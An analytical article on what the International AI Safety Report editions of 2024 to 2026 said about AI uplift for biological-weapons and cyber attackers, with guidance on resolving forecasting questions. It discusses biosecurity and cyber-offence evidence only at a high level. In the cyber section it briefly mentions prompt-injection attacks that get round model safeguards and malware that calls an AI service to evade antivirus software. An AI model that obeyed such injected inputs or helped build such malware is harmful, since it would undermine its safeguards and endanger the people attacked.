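# What the International AI Safety Report Said About AI Help to Biological and Cyber Attackers, 2025 to 2026, and How to Resolve Forecasting Questions on It

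## The report series and why forecasters would use it to settle questions

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people might limit it. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots that write both prose and code. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. Independent experts write it, and a panel of government nominees comments on the drafts. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the team published two full editions and two shorter updates. All four touch on governments' shared worries that AI will help people make biological weapons and attack computer systems.

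### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The series began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a report that would give them a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The UK government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

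The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), presented the work of 75 experts in May 2024, in time for a second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris, and had 96 contributing experts. Its subtitle repeats most of the interim report's title, so a loose citation can refer to either text.

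After that the team stopped relying on one big publication a year. In the foreword to the First Key Update (*International AI Safety Report*), Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes in AI can happen within months, sometimes weeks, too fast for a yearly publication to keep up. That October 2025 update covers new capabilities and their implications for selected risks. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*), published six weeks later, covers technical safeguards and risk management. Both are deliberately selective. The second, for example, leaves society's ability to recover from attacks to the 2026 edition. A subject's absence from an update therefore does not mean that the team has withdrawn what the last full edition said about it.

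The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. They kept the biology and cyber sections under the same section numbers.

| Text | Published | Evidence runs to | Where biology and cyber appear |
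|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | May 2024 at the latest | Sections 4.1.4 ("dual use science risks") and 4.1.3 |
| January 2025 edition | January 2025 | Before 5 December 2024, except in the chair's note | Sections 2.1.4 and 2.1.3 |
| October 2025 update | 15 October 2025 | No single date; some figures are "as of August 2025" | Two short passages on risks |
| November 2025 update | 25 November 2025 | November 2025 at the latest | As background to safeguards |
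| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | Before December 2025 | Sections 2.1.4 and 2.1.3 |

The third column gives the evidence cut-off, the date after which the writers took in no new findings. This date matters more to a forecaster than the publication date. If a question asks whether the 2026 edition will cite a laboratory study published in January 2026, the answer is almost certainly no, however strong the study, because the writers stopped collecting evidence in December 2025. By October 2026, the newest evidence in the latest edition is more than ten months old.

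### Since February 2026

No further Key Update or correction has come to light since the 2026 edition, and no date for a third edition either. The evidence for this is indirect. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) and its companion page, *Second key update* (2025), both last revised on 1 June 2026, still count exactly two updates. Something could have come out over the summer, so anyone about to resolve a question should look at the series' own website first. (Secondary pages also contain slips. The same department's page on the second edition, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), puts its publication in February 2025, a year too early.)

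On 5 February 2026 the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report reissued its press release with an added link and one more quotation. These changes affected only the press release, so the reissue was not a correction to the report, though it may look like one.

The summit calendar is probably the best guide to when the next edition will appear, since the interim report and both full editions each came out shortly before a summit. That pattern rests on three cases, and nothing obliges the team to keep to it. Some advance notice seems likely, because the press release for the second update, AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, gave early 2026 as the date of the edition that followed.

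A carelessly worded question could confuse this series with a newer one. On 1 July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) names Bengio as the panel's co-chair, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. The subject matter also overlaps, since one of the panel's seven domains includes security. In a question that opens in late 2026, "the Bengio report" could mean either document. "The interim report" is also ambiguous, because an actual Interim Report came out in May 2024, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from February 2026, describes the October 2025 update as an "interim update".

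### One edition, several wordings

The 2026 edition runs to about 220 pages, and few policymakers will read them all, so it states its main conclusions more than once, at different lengths. Below, "layer" means any part of an edition that states conclusions.

The January 2025 edition opens with forewords, a chair's note, a list of key findings and an executive summary. The topic sections follow, each starting with a box of key information before the body text. The 2026 edition has a similar structure, but it has no chair's note and replaces the key findings with a list of key developments since the previous edition. The two updates are simpler, with a foreword, highlights, key information boxes and body text. A separate document, the Extended Summary for Policymakers, accompanies the 2026 edition, so a question that refers only to "the summary" of that edition is ambiguous.

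The wording shifts from layer to layer. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards, because their tests had not settled whether the models could help beginners make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe this three times in the opening pages of the 2026 edition:

- In the key developments, the companies could not rule out that the models could "meaningfully help" novices.
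- In the executive summary the verb is "assist", and "meaningfully" has gone.
- In the introduction, the companies were unable to "confidently" rule the possibility out.

The report's wording varies from page to page, which matters to a forecaster whose question depends on the word "meaningful", though not to a minister who only wants the gist.

Press releases are not part of the edition and can differ from it even more. According to the key developments, AI agents can "reliably" complete programming tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. In the press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that they can complete some tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Both are probably right, because the tasks AI can complete are shorter when the required success rate is higher. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues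 reported that the best systems could complete tasks of over two hours half the time. Even so, a question on whether AI can complete "tasks of an hour or more" could resolve yes from the release and no from the edition it announces.

Layers can also differ in the evidence behind them. The experts finished writing the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Soon afterwards, OpenAI shared results showing that its o3 model beat all earlier models on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added the chair's note to cover these results. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments, but acknowledged that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world. The cut-off applied only to the experts' text, since the chair's note also mentions a model from January 2025, the month of publication.

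### Uplift, novices, experts and proxy tasks

Four terms recur in everything that follows.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people finish a laboratory exercise with a web browser, and that 30 out of another 100 finish it with a browser and a chatbot. The uplift is 10 percentage points in absolute terms, or 50% in relative terms (30/20 = 1.5). A question about "50% uplift" that doesn't name the measure could therefore resolve yes or no on this result.

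Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the AI system with people who don't. A model that outscores biologists on a written test has shown knowledge, which is a reason to suspect uplift, but the test doesn't measure whether people do better with the model's help. Bengio and colleagues used the word more loosely in the October 2025 update, when they wrote in a summary line that AI capabilities are "uplifting both biological and cyber threats" without giving a baseline. Whether that line counts as a finding of uplift depends on how a question defines the term.

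In the biological context, a novice is typically someone with at most a bachelor's degree in the relevant field, and an expert is someone with a PhD or more. Many people, including skilled laboratory technicians, fall in between. Evidence about how much AI helps one group is weak evidence about how much it helps the other. Help for novices would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while help for experts would add few new attackers but could make a capable group more dangerous.

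A proxy task is a harmless task that stands in for a step of weapons work that researchers cannot lawfully or safely test. For example, they might ask volunteers to grow a harmless microbe by a method that would also work for a dangerous one. Success on the proxy is evidence about the real step, and the strength of that evidence depends on how alike the two are. People who manage the harmless version could still fail to obtain the pathogen or keep it alive. Bengio and colleagues similarly cautioned in the October 2025 update that laboratory evaluations may miss much of the complexity of actual weapons development.

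### What forecasters want from the report

A forecasting question is about something unknown and should have a definite answer by a fixed date. Forecasters answer with probabilities. Later, someone resolves the question by declaring the answer yes or no, or by declaring the question void if its wording no longer allows a clear answer. The resolution source is the document or body named in the question to decide the answer, and the resolution rule is the clause that specifies which of the source's statements counts.

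An invented example is the question "Will the next full edition of the International AI Safety Report, if published before 1 July 2027, state in its executive summary that AI gave novices uplift on a biological proxy task?" The next full edition is the resolution source, and the words "in its executive summary" are the resolution rule. Without those words, whoever resolves the question has to choose among the report's layers after publication, possibly knowing which forecasters each choice favours.

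Under a vague resolution rule, a forecaster's score could depend on which page the resolver happened to open. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if the answer is no and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, more than five times as much, if it is yes. If a question spans more than one text, the rule must also specify whether to use the first statement, the latest one or the chair's own summary.

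Question writers still have good reasons to use the report. Forecasters want to know whether AI has brought a biological or major cyber attack closer, but no public measure of this exists. Biological attacks are rare, and, as Bengio noted in the January 2025 edition, much of the relevant research on biological and chemical risk is classified. The report is free to read, and nominees of about thirty countries with different interests have commented on it. Because it comes out repeatedly, a question writer can ask the same question about successive editions and see whether the answer changes. The 2026 edition also includes capability forecasts that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

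The report is hard to use for settling yes-or-no questions because its experts did not set out to give such verdicts. In the introduction to the January 2025 edition, Bengio warned that in many cases the report "does not put forward confident views" because researchers had not reached a consensus on the risks. He said it offers a snapshot of where they agree and disagree. The 2026 edition is also a synthesis and makes no policy recommendations. It is written for policymakers facing what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may choose measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. To inform them honestly, the report has to spend a lot of space on what is still unknown.

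The passages quoted above do not settle a question such as "According to the 2026 edition, does AI meaningfully help novices make biological weapons?" Companies could not rule this out, which is consistent with either answer. "Does the 2026 edition report that AI companies could not rule this out?" is a less interesting question, but it resolves yes from the key developments, the executive summary or the introduction, as long as the question writer does not require the word "meaningfully".

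## Reading the biological and chemical conclusions in order

The May 2024 report compared AI with the internet and found little difference. By February 2026, the report's most prominent sentence on biological weapons was about what AI companies could not rule out. Part of that change came from new evidence and part from new wording. The easiest way to separate the two is to read the reports in order and check what they cite for each claim.

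### May 2024: about as useful as the internet

The interim report set a low baseline. At that time, Bengio recalled in the January 2025 edition, the laboratory plans that language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) produced showed "no significant improvement over those compiled from the internet". Researchers who tested a range of models found the same for weapons plans, even though GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, correctly answered 60–75% of a set of questions relevant to bioweapons.

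"No significant improvement" is a weaker finding than "no improvement", because a small study can easily miss a modest effect. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues criticised the earlier uplift studies for their small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and added that better models had quickly made the results out of date.

### January 2025: lower barriers, but no published laboratory test of novices

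In the key information box on biological and chemical attacks, Bengio wrote of growing evidence that AI benefits science while "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development for both novices and experts". In the next sentence, he wrote that new language models can generate technical instructions whose "practical utility for novices remains uncertain".

The two sentences are compatible if one reads "barriers" loosely. According to the body text, language models had helped novices develop plans faster than they could with the internet alone. Faster planning lowers a barrier in a sense, even if the novice then fails to carry out the plan. Bengio made the same distinction when he wrote that a well-formulated plan does not imply success, because the work also takes expertise, materials and physical skill.

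Most of the new evidence came from OpenAI's own tests of o1, a model from September 2024:

- Evaluators rated o1's plans above plans by experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and o1 supplied details that they could not find online.
- Its laboratory instructions beat PhD-written ones in 80% of comparisons. The figure for GPT-4 had been 55%.
- Accuracy at spotting errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.

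These gains are large, but none of them measures uplift, because the evaluators compared one text with another. Nobody attempted a laboratory task with o1's help, so we can't infer from the 80% figure how many of the instructions would have worked.

After these tests, OpenAI raised its rating of o1's biological risk from "low" to "medium", concluding that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Bengio pointed out that OpenAI did not assess whether the model was useful to novices. The strongest new evidence therefore covers only experts, although the headline refers to both experts and novices.

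The report's shorter summaries omit most of this. In the key findings, Bengio mentioned the change of rating but did not name OpenAI or explain that the rating depended on help for experts. In the executive summary, he wrote that an AI system "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet", which is a cautious way to describe a 72% success rate. In the key information box, he left out "sometimes" and wrote that the models' instructions "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD".

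In the chair's note, Bengio added that advances in scientific ability had previously produced more evidence of biological risk, and that o3 might continue the trend. For the moment, he wrote, there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". The phrase "rule out" was therefore already in the January 2025 edition. It also appears in the key information box, where Bengio warned that rapid progress on tests was making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models".

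Evidence about anything beyond planning was thin. Nobody had published an evaluation of how well novices do laboratory work when a language model instructs them, and Bengio wrote that this left the credibility of the risk open to substantial debate. A recent model scored 100% and 80% on two simulated tasks from the last stages of weapons work, but details of the tests were not available, so it is hard to say how closely the tasks resembled the real difficulties. The models also often left out safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment. Such omissions could cause a serious accident, and they make it less plausible that a beginner could just follow the instructions.

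The edition also has evidence on how experts could use AI tools that design molecules. One such tool could design proteins that attach to their targets up to 300 times more strongly than existing alternatives, which is useful in medicine and potentially in weapons. Researchers had also taken a chemical design tool meant to reduce toxicity and used it to increase toxicity. Most of the edition's material on chemical weapons is about such tools. Bengio thought many of them were too complex for novices, although developers were starting to connect them to chatbots.

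### October and November 2025: a precaution becomes the main news

Two claims in the October 2025 update don't quite match. In the summary line, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats. In the body text, they wrote that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", which presumably means that AI does not yet do so, or that nobody has shown that it does. They also called the evidence base "limited and contested" and reported significant debate about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker. The summary line is probably a compressed version of the body text that leaves out the hedges.

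The most striking new evidence was a test of troubleshooting in virology, on which an AI model, identified in the 2026 edition as o3, did better than 94% of the experts. That figure is a ranking, not the share of questions o3 answered correctly. The experts were answering questions in their own specialties, according to a personal account by one of the people behind a later laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Bengio and colleagues noted that the test drew on knowledge that virologists consider rare, so textbook recall is a less likely explanation for a good score. Still, the test only involved answering questions, and nobody had to carry out o3's advice.

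The same update describes how three companies tightened their safeguards in 2025. Their reasons differed:

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3. This is its own category for models that need more security against theft and tighter limits on misuse for weapons. Anthropic could not establish that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would show this.
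- OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no definitive evidence that they could help novices create biological weapons, but was unable to rule it out.
- Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it judged the model's technical knowledge sufficient to count as an early warning sign.

Only OpenAI's reason, as Bengio and colleagues described it there, mentions novices. Google DeepMind took a precaution because of a positive finding about the model's knowledge, not because it had failed to rule something out.

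Bengio and colleagues omitted these differences from the introduction to the November 2025 update, published six weeks later. They wrote that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because testing "could not rule out the possibility" of misuse to help create biological weapons. A footnote identifies the developers as the three companies discussed above. For this claim they cited the October update and the companies' own documents on the same models, so the November sentence adds no new evidence, and treating the two updates as independent warnings would count the same company decisions twice.

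The rest of the November update covers safeguards in general, but its discussion of removing harmful material from training data is relevant to biology. Early evidence suggests that this works better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. But training sets are so large that developers would struggle to be sure they had removed everything.

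### February 2026: expert-level answers and mixed evidence of uplift

The 2026 edition then used the merged version of the three companies' decisions as its headline. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that multiple developers had added safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" to develop biological and chemical weapons. The reference to novices is back, and it now applies to every developer the sentence covers.

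The executive summary also includes chemical weapons, whereas the equivalent statement in the key developments and the key information box covers only biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges in its body text that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. The executive summary therefore extends the claim to the subject with less evidence behind it.

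A box in the body text covers each company separately and gives more of their reasoning. OpenAI's "High capability" label is for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". The company first activated the matching safeguards in 2025 and described this as a "precautionary approach". Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released at Level 3, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first to trigger Google DeepMind's early warning for chemical and biological risk. Three firsts in one year suggest that the models had changed, but they also reflect the thresholds, which each company sets for itself.

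The 2026 edition is more definite than its predecessor about what AI systems know. Bengio and colleagues wrote that these systems "match or exceed expert performance" on many benchmarks (standardised tests) relevant to biological weapons. They addressed whether this knowledge helps people in the subsection's heading, which ends "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed".

The positive result in the mixed evidence comes from a trial that Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards). Anthropic compared people who used AI systems without the relevant safeguards with people who had only the internet, on tasks that served as proxies for acquiring a bioweapon. Bengio and colleagues described the AI's help as "substantial". Their account doesn't give the number of participants or their scores, so a question that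 depends on the size of the effect would also have to name the system card as a source.

The earlier studies, by contrast, found no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues had doubts about their quality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had helped fund another study, on uplift for novices, but had not yet reported the results.

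About two pages after the word "mixed", the report gave a more confident summary in a list of updates since the previous edition. It said that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", although larger studies are needed to confirm this. It cited three works, including Anthropic's system card and the virology test on which o3 did so well. The virology test supports the claim only indirectly, because it compares AI with experts and has no group working with the internet alone. Most of the support has to come from Anthropic's trial, which, like the o1 tests a year earlier, is a company's evaluation of its own product.

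Better evidence is hard to get because researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons could accidentally break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

Evidence about biological design tools also grew. Researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, which infects only bacteria. Another group judged that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about 14% of the highest-performing tools. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Some of these tools fall within the edition's definition of general-purpose AI, so a forecasting question meant to cover only chatbots has to exclude them explicitly.

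### The passages side by side

The first row quotes the January 2025 edition's retrospective account. Each of the other rows comes from the text named in its first column.

| Date | Layer | Quotation | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Body text of the January 2025 edition | "no significant improvement over those compiled from the internet" | Comparison of AI-generated laboratory plans with plans from the internet |
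| January 2025 | Executive summary | "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet" | OpenAI's tests of o1 |
| January 2025 | Key information | "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development for both novices and experts" | o1 tests, faster planning by novices, molecular design tools |
| January 2025 | Key information | "their practical utility for novices remains uncertain" | Absence of published tests of novices in the laboratory |
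| October 2025 | Key information | "uplifting both biological and cyber threats" | None in the box itself |
| October 2025 | Body text | "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | Company evaluations; the virology test is cited nearby |
| November 2025 | Introduction | "could not rule out the possibility" | October 2025 update and documents from three developers |
| February 2026 | Key developments | "could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons" (as something that testing could not rule out) | Developers' tests before release |
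| February 2026 | Executive summary | "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" | Developers' tests before release |
| February 2026 | Body text | "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed" | Anthropic's trial against earlier studies with little or no effect |
| February 2026 | Body text | "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" | Anthropic's system card, the virology test and one further work |

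### Is "could not rule out" a stronger claim?

The January 2025 headline is that AI systems lower some barriers, while the headline a year later is about what developers could not rule out. A forecaster asking whether the experts have become more worried could reasonably read the change as either an escalation or a retreat.

Three differences support the case for escalation. First, lowering "some barriers" could mean only saving a novice a few days of reading, while the possibility developers were trying to rule out in the 2026 headline is that a novice gets help developing an actual weapon. Second, the concern has shifted from experts to novices, since OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1 was based on help for experts. Third, in the January 2025 edition one company had raised its rating, and by 2026 three companies had tightened their safeguards.

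The case for retreat is that "could not rule out" is a weaker claim about the world than saying that AI helps novices build weapons. If AI does help them, an honest and competent developer will be unable to rule it out. But a developer may also be unable to rule it out because its tests are too crude to clear a harmless model.

How much should the statement move a forecaster? With some invented numbers, suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a new model gives novices meaningful help. Suppose also that if it does, the developer's tests will fail to rule this out 95% of the time. The result then depends on how often the tests fail to clear a model that gives no such help:

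- If they fail to clear half of such models, the probability rises to about 32%, since 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.32.
- If they fail to clear only one in ten, it rises to about 70%, since 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.70.

None of the four texts gives a figure for this failure rate. The reliance on proxy tasks suggests that it is high, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it is unclear whether current evaluations under- or overestimate the risk. The rate has probably risen over time, because once models match experts on most written tests, developers can no longer cite a low score as reassurance, regardless of how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Bengio predicted roughly this in January 2025.

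The later headline is therefore best treated as a different claim. It reports a decision that companies made under uncertainty, and as a report of that decision it is well supported, because the companies published their reasons. It is a poor measure of how much AI helps anyone. The 2026 edition also kept the older claim in the opening paragraphs of its section on biological and chemical risks, where Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". Someone who compared only the two headlines might wrongly conclude that the report had dropped the claim about barriers.

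Between the two editions, the evidence about AI's own performance got stronger. AI went from beating PhD-written plans in one company's tests to outperforming most specialists on a test of practical troubleshooting. The evidence that people achieve more with AI stayed weak, growing from almost nothing to one positive trial, and large gaps remain.

### After the cut-off: a laboratory trial with 153 novices

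Fifteen days after the 2026 edition came out, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the kind of study that Bengio had found missing in January 2025. In this randomised trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a lab for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, so they fit the January 2025 edition's usual definition of a novice. The researchers assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant attempted five tasks that together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had the materials and equipment, but no protocols or teacher.

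The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included o3 and Claude Opus 4, the models behind the 94% figure and the Level 3 safeguards. Participants used the models with the safety filters switched off. If expert-level answers easily led to practical success, this trial would probably have shown it.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference of one person is far from statistically significant.

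The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference, because so few people finished that it had little power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

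The secondary results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, that gap was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers the success rate) to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

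*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, summarises the results fairly. The main result gave Active Site "some confidence there was not a large effect", and the other results pointed to modest help.

The participants' experience helps explain the gap between test scores and laboratory work. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences on the task that required exact ones. The AI group considered the models less useful at the end of the trial than in the second week, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Experts can do both, so the trial is weak evidence about how much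 AI would help them.

Forecasters had expected AI to make a much clearer difference. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the forecast success rates for the core tasks were 27% with AI and 12% without. Both were too high, and the predicted advantage for AI did not appear. Anyone forecasting the next trial should probably start by assuming that novices will find the work harder than specialists think.

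Hong and colleagues' trial was very probably the study that the 2026 edition called pending. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced a study of novices on a multi-step laboratory procedure, with one group using AI and the other only the internet. Independent experts in biosafety and national security were to review the results before release. Hong and colleagues named the forum as one of two funders, which fits the edition's phrase "jointly funded", and they had a similar advisory board. Their data collection ended in August 2025, so at the edition's cut-off the trial was finished but unreported. However, the Frontier Model Forum described one AI model and one procedure, whereas the trial used many models and five tasks. The plan may have grown. Bengio and colleagues did not describe the pending study's design, so the identification remains an inference.

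If the result had arrived in time, "mixed" would still have been the right word, though the evidence for small effects would have been stronger. The result does not contradict Anthropic's trial, because the tasks were different. Anthropic's task stood in for acquiring a bioweapon, while Hong and colleagues tested bench skills and supplied the materials. Their participants also did not have to combine the steps into one project or set up a laboratory. A real attacker would face those obstacles as well, though perhaps with more time and more practice at getting answers from AI.

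The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, more than a year ago, and participants had it for only the last few days. Any threshold decisions that developers announced in 2026 also came too late for the 2026 edition. They may well shape the headline of the next edition, but until that edition appears, forecasters have to look for them in the companies' system cards.

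## Reading the cyber conclusions in order

The biology headline changed its subject between the two full editions. The cyber sections are easier to follow because they return to the same three questions: whether attackers use AI, whether an AI system can carry out an attack without people, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report was much more confident that attackers use AI and slightly less reassuring about what AI can do alone, but it was no closer to establishing which side gains more.

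In a typical cyberattack, the attacker studies a target, finds a vulnerability (a software flaw that someone can exploit), breaks in, moves through the network, and steals data or destroys systems. An AI system can be very good at one of these stages and very bad at the next, so a high score on one task is weak evidence that it can carry out a whole attack.

### Whether attackers use AI

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said in its key information box that attackers "are beginning to use" AI, "presenting growing but currently limited risks". Its examples were mostly support work for hacking. State-sponsored groups had "reportedly" used AI to translate technical papers, analyse publicly known vulnerabilities, fix errors in scripts and look for ways to avoid detection.

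By October 2025, Bengio and colleagues had dropped "beginning to". They wrote that, according to AI companies, state-linked and criminal groups were "actively using AI models" for much the same tasks, including writing code for hacking tools. They also cited a Europol finding that malicious language models were spreading on the open and dark web, and a prediction by the UK National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly (95–100% confidence) make cyber offence more effective by 2027. That prediction is the Centre's, so it shouldn't count if a question asks what the report's own writers predict.

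The November 2025 update has almost nothing on this. The attacks it covers are mainly on AI systems, such as prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. One crowdsourced study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks of this kind. A forecasting question about "AI cyberattacks" therefore has to specify whether it means attacks that use AI or attacks on AI systems.

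In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there is now "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI". Underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Security researchers have also found experimental malware that, while running, uses an AI service to generate code meant to evade antivirus software. This design is vulnerable because the AI provider can suspend the attacker's account.

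Most of the "strong evidence" comes from AI companies. All four references behind the statement about nation-state groups carry the asterisk that the series uses for company publications. This is good evidence that attackers use AI, because a company can read what its users typed. It probably misses a lot of use, though, because companies can't see what attackers do with freely downloadable models on their own machines. Companies also can't see what an attacker would have managed without their models, so their evidence is of little use for judging how much AI helps attackers.

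### From use to effect

The 2026 edition has a table that keeps use and effect apart, and it is probably the most useful page in the cyber section for anyone writing a question. For each type of threat, Bengio and colleagues recorded how common it had become between 2024 and 2025, what evidence there was that AI is involved, and how much AI had probably contributed to the trend. In condensed form:

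| Threat | Trend | Evidence of AI involvement | Judged contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Up; identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025 | Confirmed use in real operations | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Steady at a high level | Confirmed use in real operations | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and credentials | Up; ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year | Indications that AI can meaningfully assist | Limited, and likely secondary to other factors |
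| Developing attacks | Up; attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws faster | Indications that AI can meaningfully assist | Some, but likely secondary to other factors |

The last column shows that the 87% rise in ransomware in the second column cannot simply be attributed to AI. Attacks can rise for many reasons, and some of the rise may only reflect better detection.

Bengio and colleagues were most confident about phishing, which they placed outside the scope of the section and included only for comparison. They thought AI was a minor factor in break-ins and malware, the core of the section. But they added that some people stealing data would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI, which is the closest the cyber section comes to claiming uplift for novices.

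The 2026 edition states in its key information box that it is uncertain whether AI has increased "the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks". A few pages later, in the body text, it states that AI "is contributing to observed increases in attack speed and scale", though its exact effect on frequency is unknown. Both statements can be true if AI plays some part in a rise that might have happened anyway. But the question "Does the 2026 edition state that AI has increased the scale of cyberattacks?" could resolve either way, depending on which passage the resolver uses.

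### Whether AI can carry out an attack alone

Bengio recalled that before the interim report of May 2024, AI could carry out simple attacks but not sophisticated ones. By January 2025, it had "demonstrated capabilities in low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity tasks".

Much of the evidence for that phrase came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden string of text. Without guidance, models could not solve any challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. With better tools, or with one model advising another, they performed about as well as people who had 35 minutes per task.

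Breaking into real networks was harder for AI systems than finding flaws in programs. Bengio wrote that published systems "have not yet autonomously executed real-world intrusions into networks and systems". An AI system looking for flaws in a program can usually read the source code, but an intruder has to work out from the outside how an unfamiliar system behaves, and one wrong character can make an attempt fail.

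The same edition reports that AI systems had "autonomously found and exploited vulnerabilities" in real open-source projects. This is compatible with the sentence about intrusions, because exploiting a flaw in a copy of a program is different from breaking into somebody's network. But a question that asks whether AI has "autonomously exploited real software" would resolve yes on the January 2025 text, and a forecaster who remembers only the more reassuring sentence about intrusions may expect a no.

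In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could "compete with top human teams in hacking competitions". They still saw "significant weaknesses" in the systems' ability to carry out full attack sequences without human guidance, and said the main near-term threat was people working with AI.

The 2026 edition makes two different claims about autonomous cyberattacks. In the key information box, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems are automating more parts of cyberattacks "but cannot yet execute them autonomously". In the body text, they wrote only that AI systems "have not been reported to conduct end-to-end cyberattacks" in real-world use. The second claim is easier to defend because it is about the public record rather than ability. An autonomous attack could go unreported, since the attacker would have little reason to announce it and the victim might not be able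 to tell whether a person or a program had carried it out.

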